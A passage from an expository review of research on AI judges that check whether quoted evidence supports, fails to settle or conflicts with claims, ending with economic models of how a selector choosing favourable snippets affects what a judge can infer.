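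Statistical claims are harder still. Their example is the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". Any single article is consistent with this claim, whether or not it contains the word. Even a hundred quoted articles would reveal little about the overall share unless the judge knew how the selector had picked them. Supporting the claim takes a count, which doesn't appear in any of the articles.

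Sometimes a source states the negative claim directly, as when a historian writes that no president ever held a certain post. A short quotation can then support the claim, but the judge is trusting that the historian checked. When no such statement exists, Menick and colleagues suggest having an opponent search for a counterexample and accepting the claim if the opponent finds none. The verdict then depends on how well the opponent searched. They think statistical claims need a stronger procedure but do not describe one.

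GopherCite's limit of one quotation causes a similar problem for ordinary claims that combine facts from different passages. Each fact may have a sentence that supports it, with no single passage that contains them all.

### How far people agree about support

Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators and had five of them rate each output. Across four datasets, pairs of annotators agreed on attribution in 88% to 92% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but allows more than two raters, was between 0.69 and 0.79. By the end of the project, rating an answer in a conversation took a little over a minute, and rating a news summary took more than four minutes.

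Agreement was lower when two of the researchers rated 50 outputs from each of two datasets. The annotators matched the researchers' verdicts on 86% of summaries and 78% of conversational answers, with alphas of 0.61 and 0.54. The researchers tended to be stricter. For example, one question was about a charity that the musician John Mayer works for, and the document's sentence about the charity's founding called the founder only "Mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, but the researchers did not think the document made clear that this was the same person. Both positions are reasonable. The annotators' agreement with each other was high partly because they tended to accept such unclear cases.

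Such disagreements end up in the tests that researchers use to grade automatic checkers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Each example has a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. The researchers had four large models check every example, then reviewed by hand 344 where a model disagreed with the label and gave a coherent reason. They concluded that 117 labels (6.7% of the whole collection) were wrong and that 159 examples (9.1%) had no clear answer. One football example depended on whether the reader knew that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same club.

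These shares do not apply to the original benchmarks. Seo and colleagues had removed about 42% of the examples because the statement was too vague to check by itself. They also never inspected examples on which all four models agreed with the label, so any errors the models share with the original annotators remain in the data.

### Small models as support checkers

A chatbot's reply may contain dozens of statements, and checking each against several documents with a large model is expensive. Early attempts to automate the task cheaply had mixed results. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 judged support with about 85% accuracy, but the researchers warned that the result could have been inflated because the answers came from Microsoft's New Bing, which also ran on GPT-4. *AttributionBench* (2024) tested GPT-4, a specially trained GPT-3.5 and several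 open models, and concluded that automatic checking was still very difficult.

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a family of small checkers and a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, that combined ten existing datasets. The best of the original checkers, with 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 50% for guessing. Checking the 13,000 test examples cost 24 cents with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. On answers to expert-written questions, both models scored about 59%.

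The small model's strength came from its training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish the fact only together, and then a document containing both. Leaving out one sentence produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. Word matching can barely tell the two documents apart, so the model had to learn to combine sentences.

Later work has made the small checkers look weaker. Seo and colleagues tested a newer MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters alongside larger models given no worked examples. It ranked second of nine on the original labels, but fell to fifth after the corrections, behind models such as OpenAI's o1. The corrections may have helped the large models somewhat, because an example was considered for correction only if a large model had disagreed with its label. The ranking excludes the four models used to flag these disagreements,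 but similar models could still have benefited.

The gap widened when o1 was given nine worked examples in its instructions. It then scored 88.7 on the corrected set, against 81.2 for MiniCheck. (These are macro F1 scores, which are out of 100 and weight supported and unsupported statements equally.) MiniCheck was only about 3 points behind on general and scientific statements, but it trailed by 10 points when the evidence came from several articles and by 16 on complex material such as financial tables. Seo and colleagues then trained their own small model with extra examples that required several steps of reasoning, and it improved by 5 to 8 points on these two kinds of material. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show the limit of what current models can do.

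A checker's average score also doesn't show how its errors differ between systems. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that checkers misjudge systems' factual accuracy by inconsistent amounts. A developer therefore cannot safely use one estimate of H and one of F to correct every system's score.

High scores may also come mostly from easy cases. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for about 30,000 examples from LLM-AggreFact. In most of them, it only had to find a passage that stated or contradicted the claim. No more than about 0.9% of the examples in any dataset involved checking a claim step by step. These results probably overstate how easy the benchmark is, because Rao and Callison-Burch dropped the fifth of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label, and these likely include many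 of the hard ones.

They also trained a very small checker, with one billion parameters, and classified its mistakes. On LLM-AggreFact, its most common mistake was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document. On scientific claims, it was usually too cautious, rejecting claims unless the document explicitly stated every component. The first kind of mistake raises F and the second lowers H, so a stricter cut-off would reduce the first but increase the second.

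In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, the document gives the boiling point of water as 212F and the claim is that water boils at 100C. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck rejects the claim. The smaller checker accepts it, although its written reasoning includes the false statement that 100C is equivalent to 100F. Rao and Callison-Burch count the rejection as a failure of reasoning, but whether it is one depends on what outside knowledge the judge may use. Seo and colleagues would call an example ambiguous if it depends on a fact that the document doesn't contain, and Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to assume nothing beyond the text. A benchmark that doesn't specify what outside knowledge is allowed will mark some careful judges as wrong.

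### Slightly strengthened claims

In the boiling-point example, the document lacks a fact that the judge needs, but a judge can also go wrong when the text it sees contains everything necessary. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026) is a small pilot study of 30 cases on UK immigration, international education and software. Each case gave models short reference notes and a question with three parts, some of which the notes did not cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times, and a judge model classified every part of every response.

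When the two models were not told to keep to the notes, they made unsupported claims about 71% and 90% of the parts that the notes left out. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the notes reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. Most of the remaining failures were answers that overstated the notes. For example, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "No", and "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5".

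An answer of the second kind repeats nearly everything in the notes but omits one word. Its details are genuine and it is plainly relevant. A checker that relies on shared words would find it well supported, but it is false for an applicant whose programme is one of the exceptions.

Mohammadi tested the judge by labelling three samples of ten responses himself, with 30 parts in each sample, before looking at its verdicts. In the first sample, the scheme had no separate category for a correct answer with an unsupported addition, and he and the judge agreed on 28 of the 30 parts (kappa 0.89). After he added the category, they agreed on 18 of 30 parts in a new sample (kappa 0.45). With clearer rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with him on 20 of 30 parts in the third sample, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, agreed on 22.

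Both the judge and Mohammadi could easily tell whether a model had answered a part at all, but had trouble telling whether the answer made a stronger claim than the notes did. Mohammadi and Haiku disagreed ten times in the third sample. In three cases Haiku missed a claim that was stronger than the notes, and in three Mohammadi wrongly flagged a close paraphrase. Haiku's reading was better in two more, and the last two were borderline. One person wrote the rules and did all the labelling, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often judges miss such claims.

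RAGAS, a widely used ready-made checker, measures what share of a response's statements the context supports. It flagged all 20 responses Mohammadi gave it, including five he considered clean. It counted even "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

The choice of judge also changed the results for the full set of responses. When models had the extra instruction, the Haiku judge found unsupported additions in 2% of Claude Haiku's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. The Sonnet judge found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku's share of parts handled correctly was 10 percentage points higher than Llama's when Haiku judged, but 2 points lower when Sonnet judged. The 2-point difference is well within the margin of error.

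## Evidence that is not enough to decide

A judge can read every snippet correctly and still be unable to reach a verdict. A necessary date or condition may be missing, or the snippets may contradict each other. In either case the judge should abstain, even if the answer is true.

### What it takes to settle a question

Unlike support, which concerns one particular answer, sufficiency concerns the question. Evidence is sufficient if it settles the question without further information. For systems that answer questions from retrieved text, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context C as sufficient for question Q if and only if some answer A′ is plausible given the information in C.

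A plausible answer has to be the right kind of thing, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a judge can apply it when nobody knows the truth. Sufficient context can therefore be wrong, as with the university page that had the outdated English score.

Examples from Joren and colleagues show that the context must also single out an answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Similarly, if the question is where Bob was born, it is not enough for a text to say that his mother was born in New York. The text would be sufficient if it also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

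The sentences about Alice are sufficient only together. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that scoring each passage separately cannot reveal a missing link or an unresolved conflict. One of the automatic checkers that Joren and colleagues used has this weakness, because it splits long contexts into chunks and counts the whole as sufficient if any chunk is. It would miss an answer that depends on facts in two different chunks, as well as any contradiction between chunks.

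Joren and colleagues count both incomplete and contradictory contexts as insufficient, but a judge deciding what to do next should distinguish them. If the snippets are incomplete, a further search may supply what the judge needs. Contradictory snippets contain good reasons both to accept the answer and to reject it. More searching may resolve the contradiction, for instance by showing that one of two population figures comes from a later census, or it may just return more evidence on both sides.

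### How a cut can hide a gap

Suppose a museum's website contains this sentence: "Until 31 March, the museum is free on Sundays for residents who book online." A chatbot tells a tourist that entry will be free on a Sunday in June, and quotes "the museum is free on Sundays". The quotation is genuine and seems to prove the answer, but it omits the end date, the restriction to residents and the requirement to book online. A judge who saw either the end date or the restriction to residents would have rejected the answer.

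Some gaps are easier to see than the one in the museum snippet. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) includes the claim that the film *Colombiana* came out on 1 October 2001, along with a Wikipedia sentence that gives the date as 1 October 2011. Without the year, the sentence no longer refutes the claim, and a hasty judge might take the matching day and month as confirmation. A careful judge would notice that the year is missing from the evidence. The gap in the museum snippet is harder to notice because a short sentence without conditions reads like a general rule, so the judge would have to see the text around it.

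### Removing evidence piece by piece

Atanasova and colleagues tested how well models notice missing evidence. They trained three fact-checkers from BERT and two similar models, all much smaller than today's LLMs. Each fact-checker read a claim with evidence from Wikipedia and decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was not enough. (In one of the three datasets, the last two verdicts were combined.)

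The researchers started with claims that all three models had judged correctly, then removed part of the evidence and ran the models again. They removed either a whole sentence or a part that a sentence can lose and still read fluently, such as a prepositional phrase, subordinate clause, adjective, adverb, number or part of a date. They used grammar software to find these parts.

Three people read each of 3,000 cases selected from the results and decided, without using outside knowledge, whether the remaining evidence was enough. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81. All three models had still found the evidence sufficient in 1,000 of these cases and insufficient in another 1,000, and the models had disagreed in the rest.

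When all three models found the evidence sufficient, people judged that something necessary was missing in 430 of 1,000 cases. The models were worse at noticing missing sentences than missing phrases. Among the cases all three passed, people found the evidence insufficient in 275 of the 400 with a sentence removed and 155 of the 600 with a phrase removed. The models were much more reliable when all three reported a gap, and people agreed with them in 972 of 1,000 such cases.

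Detection also depended on the kind of phrase missing. The models noticed 63% of necessary dates that were missing, but only 21% of necessary adverbs and similar modifiers. Numbers were the second easiest to notice, and subordinate clauses the second hardest. One claim in the data is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence still confirms nearly all of the claim, which may be why such gaps are hard to spot. The researchers selected cases by how the models had responded, so these percentages don't measure how often the models would miss gaps in ordinary use.

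Some errors had little to do with reading the evidence. BERT accepted the claim that Atlantic Records had originally released the album *Unison*, although the sentence it was given mentioned only a release date. On the dataset with the most complex claims, it treated 36% of the test claims as settled when it was given no evidence.

How researchers create a gap in the evidence affects how easy it is to detect. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* argues that the choice of method limits what anyone can conclude about a fact-checker. When Atanasova and colleagues replaced the evidence with a passage about another claim, the same models recognised that it was insufficient 70% to 98% of the time. A test using only irrelevant passages would therefore have made the models look much safer than they were when the evidence was nearly complete.

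Training on shortened evidence helped models recognise whether evidence was sufficient, raising BERT's score from 58 to 75 out of 100 on the dataset with complex claims. Among the original models, ALBERT was the best at noticing gaps in the evidence but rejected sufficient evidence most often, while BERT was the worst at noticing gaps but rejected sufficient evidence least often. These models are old, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar weakness in Mohammadi's 2026 pilot study.

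### What models do when the context falls short

Joren and colleagues studied larger models from 2024. These models answered questions instead of judging answers, but they also had to decide whether a text contained enough information. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each text as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

Retrieved text made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions when it had no text and 52% when it had some. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this decrease is desirable, since many of the texts settled the question. But when the text didn't settle it, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, apparently because the text was on the right topic.

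Abstaining every time the context is insufficient would sacrifice many correct answers, because the models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had only two options to guess between. In other cases they supplied the missing information themselves. For example, one question was about who originally voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the context, this was a video game and Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game was part of the Mickey Mouse series.

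### When the evidence points both ways

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested whether model judges label mixed evidence as conflicting. The judges chose among four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is not enough. The 285 claims came from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Its annotators had labelled 150 of these claims as conflicting, 35 as lacking enough evidence, 50 as supported, and 50 as refuted. The judges received the evidence that the annotators had collected, so a poor search can't explain the judges' mistakes.

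A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, deciding by majority vote, gave a firm verdict of "supports" or "refutes" on 28 of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence (18.7%). Xu calls this error cherry-pick override. One of these claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

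Xu also tested four newer models individually. Their rates on conflicting claims were higher than the panel's:

| Judge | Firm verdicts on conflicting claims | Firm verdicts where evidence was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |

Xu concludes that the problem is not limited to conflicting evidence, because the judges gave firm verdicts at comparable rates when the evidence was insufficient. The two rates are far apart for GPT-5.6 Terra, but only 35 claims had insufficient evidence. With so few claims, Claude Sonnet 5's true rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 36%. These figures are not false acceptance rates, since a firm verdict can either accept or reject a claim.

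A second test used pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit. The four judges gave firm verdicts on 24% to 38% of these artificial conflicts, and three of them did so more often when the evidence was insufficient. But an edit may just update a fact, and then a judge who knows the dates should follow the newer sentence. For the same reason, Xu's claim that further retrieval cannot repair a conflict is too strong.

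The prompt described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, told the judges not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and included three examples that all ended in "conflicting". When Xu replaced this guidance with a short, neutral description of each verdict, all four single judges gave firm verdicts on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

#### Did the judges notice the conflict?

A judge might give a firm verdict because it overlooked the evidence on one side, or it might see both sides and choose one anyway. To find out which, Xu showed each judge the claim and evidence again in a new conversation. The judge had to decide whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and to quote a passage for each. It no longer had to give a verdict.

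GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly given a firm verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45, about two thirds of the errors. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time respectively, so they were not simply reporting conflict everywhere.

Xu decided in advance to count the test only for judges that recognised a conflict in at least 70% of the cases they had themselves labelled as conflicting. Mistral Small 4 and gpt-oss-120b did so in just over half, so the test provides little evidence about whether they had noticed the conflicts in the cases they got wrong.

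The question directed even the two judges that passed to look at both sides. Passing shows that they could recognise the conflict when asked, but they may not have considered it when reaching their original verdict. In another experiment, judges listed the evidence for and against the claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 firm verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence against its verdict.

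#### How reliable are the labels?

All these error rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels being right. Its annotators agreed fairly well overall (kappa 0.62), but the AVeriTeC paper does not report agreement on conflicting claims separately. Xu planned an independent audit but completed only a trial round, in which two reviewers labelled 20 claims and agreed on 10. One reviewer would have kept the conflicting label on three claims, and the other on two different ones.

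One person separately read the 20 claims and found nine too vague to be definitely true or false, often because they gave no time period. The dataset's category also includes claims that are true but misleading, which need not have evidence on both sides. A firm verdict may be reasonable for some claims. For example, a reader who takes the mask claim to be about people in general could defend "refutes".

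The rates for open models also depend on which service hosts them. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, the verdicts matched only 78% of the time. The model gave firm verdicts on 48% of conflicting claims with one service and 39% with the other. Xu's study is good evidence that current judges often choose a side when, according to the dataset's labels, they shouldn't, but it can't show how often that choice is a real mistake.

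### Letting the judge leave a question open

The simplest remedy is to let the judge answer that the evidence is insufficient or conflicting. Xu's panel originally had a "not enough evidence" option but no "conflicting" option, and it gave firm verdicts on 133 of the 150 conflicting claims. Adding the second option reduced this to 28, but it also made the panel too cautious on the one-sided claims. Correct verdicts on those fell from 95 to 78 out of 100, and the panel called 17 of them conflicting.

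More detailed instructions gave a better trade-off. With the detailed prompt, each of the four single judges gave 23 to 57 fewer firm verdicts on conflicting claims than with the neutral prompt, and they called slightly fewer one-sided claims conflicting. Making the judge list the evidence first had mixed results. It prevented 17 of GPT-5.6 Terra's firm verdicts on conflicting claims but made the model call 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. It prevented 14 of gpt-oss-120b's firm verdicts without increasing that second error, and it did not help Mistral Small 4.

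Developers can also train a model to answer "I don't know". When Joren and colleagues tried this, the trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. With Mistral, the training could increase abstention but reduce correct answers.

#### Requiring more confidence

Another option is to keep a firm verdict only if the judge is confident enough. Xu compared this with two other ways of blocking firm verdicts from the panel:

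| Rule added to the panel | Firm verdicts on 150 conflicting claims | Correct verdicts on 100 one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 28 | 78 |
| Average confidence must be at least 90% | 16 | 65 |
| One vote for "conflicting" blocks a firm verdict | 15 | 67 |
| A separate checker can block a firm verdict | 15 | 65 |

The checker was another model that split each claim into parts and looked for mixed evidence on any part. Each of the three rules prevented 12 or 13 firm verdicts on conflicting claims but also lost 11 to 13 correct verdicts.

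The confidence rule worked better when evidence was insufficient than when it conflicted. Xu's totals imply that the rule blocked at least five of the panel's six firm verdicts on insufficient evidence, but only 12 of 28 on conflicting evidence. The panel's average confidence was 90% when it wrongly took a side and 93% when it was right, so no cut-off could separate the two groups well.

Requiring 90% confidence would withhold more correct verdicts for each bad one it prevented in ordinary use, because Xu's sample has an unusually large share of claims with conflicting evidence. In AVeriTeC's development set, 427 of 500 claims are one-sided. If the panel's rates stayed the same there, the requirement would prevent roughly ten bad verdicts and withhold about 55 correct ones.

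Joren and colleagues reduced this problem by combining a model's confidence with a separate label for whether the context was sufficient. A simple statistical model used both to predict which answers were wrong, so insufficient context counted against an answer without automatically ruling it out. When the same share of questions was answered, this generally improved accuracy by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone, though it made no difference for one model on one dataset.

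#### Searching before abstaining

A judge can also look for more evidence before it gives up. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested a procedure for judging whether short factual answers are right:

1. The judge gives a verdict from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is below a set threshold, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, software searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt. The judge decides again, and the new verdict stands if its uncertainty is below another threshold.
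3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains, and a person can take over.

Badshah and colleagues set the thresholds using answers they already knew to be right or wrong. For each pair of thresholds, they counted the verdicts that would stand and the errors among them, then calculated an upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate. From the pairs with a limit below a target, they chose the one that kept the most verdicts.

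Showing that a judge meets a low error target takes many verdicts. With no errors in n verdicts, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so even a flawless judge needs 59 verdicts to show that its error rate is below 5%. The mathematical guarantee also applies to thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the researchers searched for the best pair in the same data. They describe a stricter version that corrects for this. In their tests, the average error rate stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge, answering model and dataset.

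Searching let the judges decide many more cases. With a target error rate of 20%, Qwen3-8B could decide 7% of cases from a set of real Google questions without search and 82% with search. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts, Llama-3.1-8B went from 40% to 85%. But 20% is a high error rate, and at a 5% target, no judge decided more than about 2% of the HotpotQA cases, even with search.

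The judges were fairly small models, and they abstained more when the answers came from a stronger model. On HotpotQA with a 20% error target, the best judge accepted or rejected only 53% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B. This share counts right and wrong answers together, so it doesn't show how many right answers stayed undecided. The error target covers both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, so it doesn't limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

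In 14% to 29% of cases, the search results made the judge less certain. This may sometimes be correct, if the new evidence reveals a conflict. A more serious problem is that the judge searches only when it is already uncertain. The museum snippet looks conclusive, so a judge who relied on it would have no reason to search for the missing date.

#### Limiting what the judge can overrule

In some systems, the judge chooses among several candidate answers, and a bad judge can replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system that limits the judge's choice. For questions with retrieved evidence, the system starts with the majority answer. The judge's preferred answer can replace it only if the preferred answer appears word for word in the evidence and the majority answer does not. If neither appears, the system can use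 a newly generated answer that does.

Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on 30 questions after settling its details. The judge alone chose the right answer three times, the majority six times, and the rule eight times. The rule kept the majority answer on 22 questions and replaced it on eight, never replacing a right answer with a wrong one. With so few questions, its advantage over the majority could easily be due to chance. On a larger set of 300 HotpotQA questions, the rule was right 17.3% of the time, the majority 15.3%, and the judge alone 15.7%.

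Under this rule, the system answers every question. If no answer appears in the evidence, it returns the majority answer. The rule can reject a right answer that uses different words from the source, and Zhang and colleagues do not count how often this happens. Because an exact match doesn't establish support, the judge can also overrule a correct majority if the snippets mention a wrong answer but leave out the right one.

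## What can be inferred from evidence that someone chose

In the experiments on insufficient evidence, nobody was trying to get a particular answer accepted. When the selector does have a preferred answer, the judge has to consider how each snippet was found. A favourable sentence drawn at random gives some idea of how common such sentences are in the source, but one chosen by a selector who wants the answer accepted shows only that the source contains at least one. The judge therefore has to estimate how likely the selector would be to find such a sentence even if the answer were wrong.

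### One favourable sentence out of twenty

Suppose a source has 20 sentences. Each sentence independently has a 0.3 probability of favouring the answer if the answer is right, and a 0.1 probability if it is wrong. A right answer therefore has six favourable sentences on average, and a wrong one has two. Before seeing any of the sentences, the judge thinks the answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

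If software draws one sentence at random and that sentence favours the answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. This raises the odds that the answer is right from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Now suppose a selector who wants the answer accepted reads all 20 sentences and shows the judge a favourable one. The selector fails only if there are none:

P(finds one | answer right) = 1 − 0.7^20 ≈ 0.999

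P(finds one | answer wrong) = 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.878

The likelihood ratio is now only 1.14, and the answer is 53% likely to be right. The judge may see the same sentence as before, but a selector defending a wrong answer could have produced one like it 88% of the time.

Four chosen sentences are much better evidence. A right answer has at least four favourable sentences with probability 0.893, and a wrong one with probability 0.133, so the likelihood ratio is about 6.7 and the posterior is 87%. A judge who treats them as four random draws calculates a ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 and a posterior of 99%. That judge expects about one such answer in 80 to be wrong, but about one in eight is.

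### Source length and evidence budget

A longer source gives the selector more chances to find something favourable. If the probabilities for each sentence stay the same, the judge should believe the following:

| Sentences in the source | After one chosen sentence | After four chosen sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 96% |
| 20 | 53% | 87% |
| 40 | 50% | 63% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |

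When a judge sees four sentences chosen to support an answer, their value as evidence depends on the length of the source. If the source has only four sentences, the judge sees all of it, so selection makes no difference. If it has 100, almost every wrong answer has four favourable sentences somewhere, so seeing them is almost no evidence that the answer is right. The same problem applies to a system that searches the web for its quotations, because it is in effect choosing from a very long source.

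The judge also needs to know the evidence budget. Suppose the selector could have shown four sentences from the 20-sentence source but showed only one. If it always shows as many favourable sentences as it can, the source contains exactly one favourable sentence. A source like that is about 40 times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one, so the answer is only 2.5% likely to be right. The same favourable sentence can justify 75%, 53% or 2.5% confidence in the answer, depending on who picked it and what else they were allowed to show.

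A judge who reasons this way can do better with an interested selector than with random sentences. The next table shows how often such a judge gives the wrong verdict on the 20-sentence source, if half the answers are right:

| Evidence budget | Errors with random sentences | Errors with sentences chosen to favour the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 44% |
| 2 | 34% | 31% |
| 3 | 31% | 18% |
| 4 | 29% | 12% |

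Reading all 20 sentences would also leave 12% errors, so four chosen sentences are enough for the best possible verdict in this example. Because the selector has searched the whole source, the judge can infer that favourable sentences are scarce if the selector can't fill the budget. A judge that treats the chosen sentences as random draws misses this and accepts the answer after any favourable sentence, so it accepts 88% of wrong answers whatever the budget.

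### What the independence assumption hides

Sentences in a real text are not independent. Suppose the 20 sentences state five facts, each four times in different words. A selector then needs only one favourable fact to fill a budget of four sentences. If the judge can't tell that the sentences repeat each other, four favourable ones give a likelihood ratio of about 2 and a posterior of 67%, instead of 87%.

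The example also treats every favourable sentence as equally strong evidence. If a sentence would almost never appear in the source unless the answer were right, it hardly matters who chose it. If the probability for wrong answers were 0.001 instead of 0.1, a single chosen sentence would raise the judge's belief to 98%. An interested selector mostly weakens ambiguous evidence, because wrong answers can have such evidence too.

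A selector can also decide where a snippet starts and stops, as with the line about Si Pond's wish for a more tangible reward. A text of 20 sentences contains far more than 20 possible extracts, and some seem favourable only because of where they are cut. A real judge also isn't given the two probabilities. It has to guess how much apparent support a selector could find for a wrong answer in a text the judge has not read.

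### If the judge assumes the worst

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyer and chooses what to reveal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may make any true statement about it, including a vague one. If he says there are at least six apples, the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to reveal how many.

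Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal but not falsify them. The salesman could always reveal everything, so he never accepts a lower valuation than full disclosure would bring. If concealing data sometimes brought a higher one, buyers would overvalue the product on average. Buyers who understand his strategy don't do this, so he can't gain by concealing anything that matters to them. The proof also requires buyers to respond to what they learn. Otherwise, they could ignore every report, and the salesman would have no reason to make an informative one.

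Without an evidence budget, the selector would show every favourable sentence in the 20-sentence source, and the judge would count the rest as unfavourable. If the selector showed four sentences, the judge could infer that the source had exactly four favourable ones, and the answer would be 59% likely to be right. With a budget of four, the answer was 87% likely to be right when four favourable sentences were shown, because the source could have contained others that the selector had no room to show.

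The argument has four premises: the selector can't lie, disclosure costs nothing, the judge knows that the selector has the information, and the judge knows what the selector wants and assumes the worst about anything missing. Each premise is doubtful when the evidence consists of snippets.

#### The selector cannot lie

Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but Grossman assumes more than that. "The museum is free on Sundays" appeared word for word on the museum's website, but it misstated the museum's policy. A sceptical judge would also have to assume the worst about the words around a snippet, or ask to see them.

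#### The judge knows what the selector has

Milgrom points out that in his model, buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests studying the case where buyers don't know how much data the salesman has, but does not do so. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts, even when releasing them would not affect the firm's future earnings. He argues that investors can't be sure the manager has any such information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who knows nothing.

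*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same effect for a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. Suppose that one sentence in a source settles the question, half the answers are right, and the selector finds the sentence 80% of the time but shows it only if it confirms the answer. In 100 cases, the judge sees a confirming quotation 40 times and nothing 60 times. The answer is right in 10 of those 60 cases, so the chance that it is right after silence is 17%, rather than the zero it would be if the selector always found the sentence. If the selector finds the sentence only 20% of the time, the chance after silence is 44%, and the judge has learned very little. Khan and colleagues' judges had this problem when they asked a debater for contrary evidence and got none.

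Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* later studied investors who may find out whether the firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news must be before the firm withholds it. This suggests that a judge would learn more from a selector's silence if it could see which pages the selector had read.

#### Disclosure costs nothing

Grossman excludes information that is hard to communicate, such as a doctor's explanation of his research on ulcers, which might require teaching the patient four years of medicine. An evidence budget creates a similar obstacle because the selector can't disclose more once the budget is used up.

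Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. If the salesman reports fewer than k, the buyer assumes the worst possible about all the rest. When evidence varies in strength and the snippets shown fill the budget, a judge can infer that no hidden snippet supports the answer more strongly than the weakest one shown. The judge still can't tell how bad the hidden evidence is, so full disclosure no longer follows.

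This rule does not hold in every setting. In a related model in *Selected Facts*, the selector sometimes holds back the strongest fact, so the judge has to allow for the case being stronger than it looks. Adding more selectors may not help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, each sender may reveal less because others are revealing more, and the receiver can end up worse off.

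#### The judge is right to be sceptical

Grossman's buyers need no experience with the seller, because they can work out his strategy from his interests. But a judge often doesn't know the selector's interests. A search tool that returns one sentence may have no stake in the answer, and GopherCite gives one quotation because its designers limited it to one. A judge who took the lack of further quotations as a sign that the answer was weak would reject many correct answers. Experiments are needed to measure how sceptical real judges are.

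### Choosing in advance what will count as persuasive

A judge limited to a small amount of evidence can still choose what to accept. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) look for the rule that minimises a listener's errors when the speaker knows the rule and always wants the listener to say yes.

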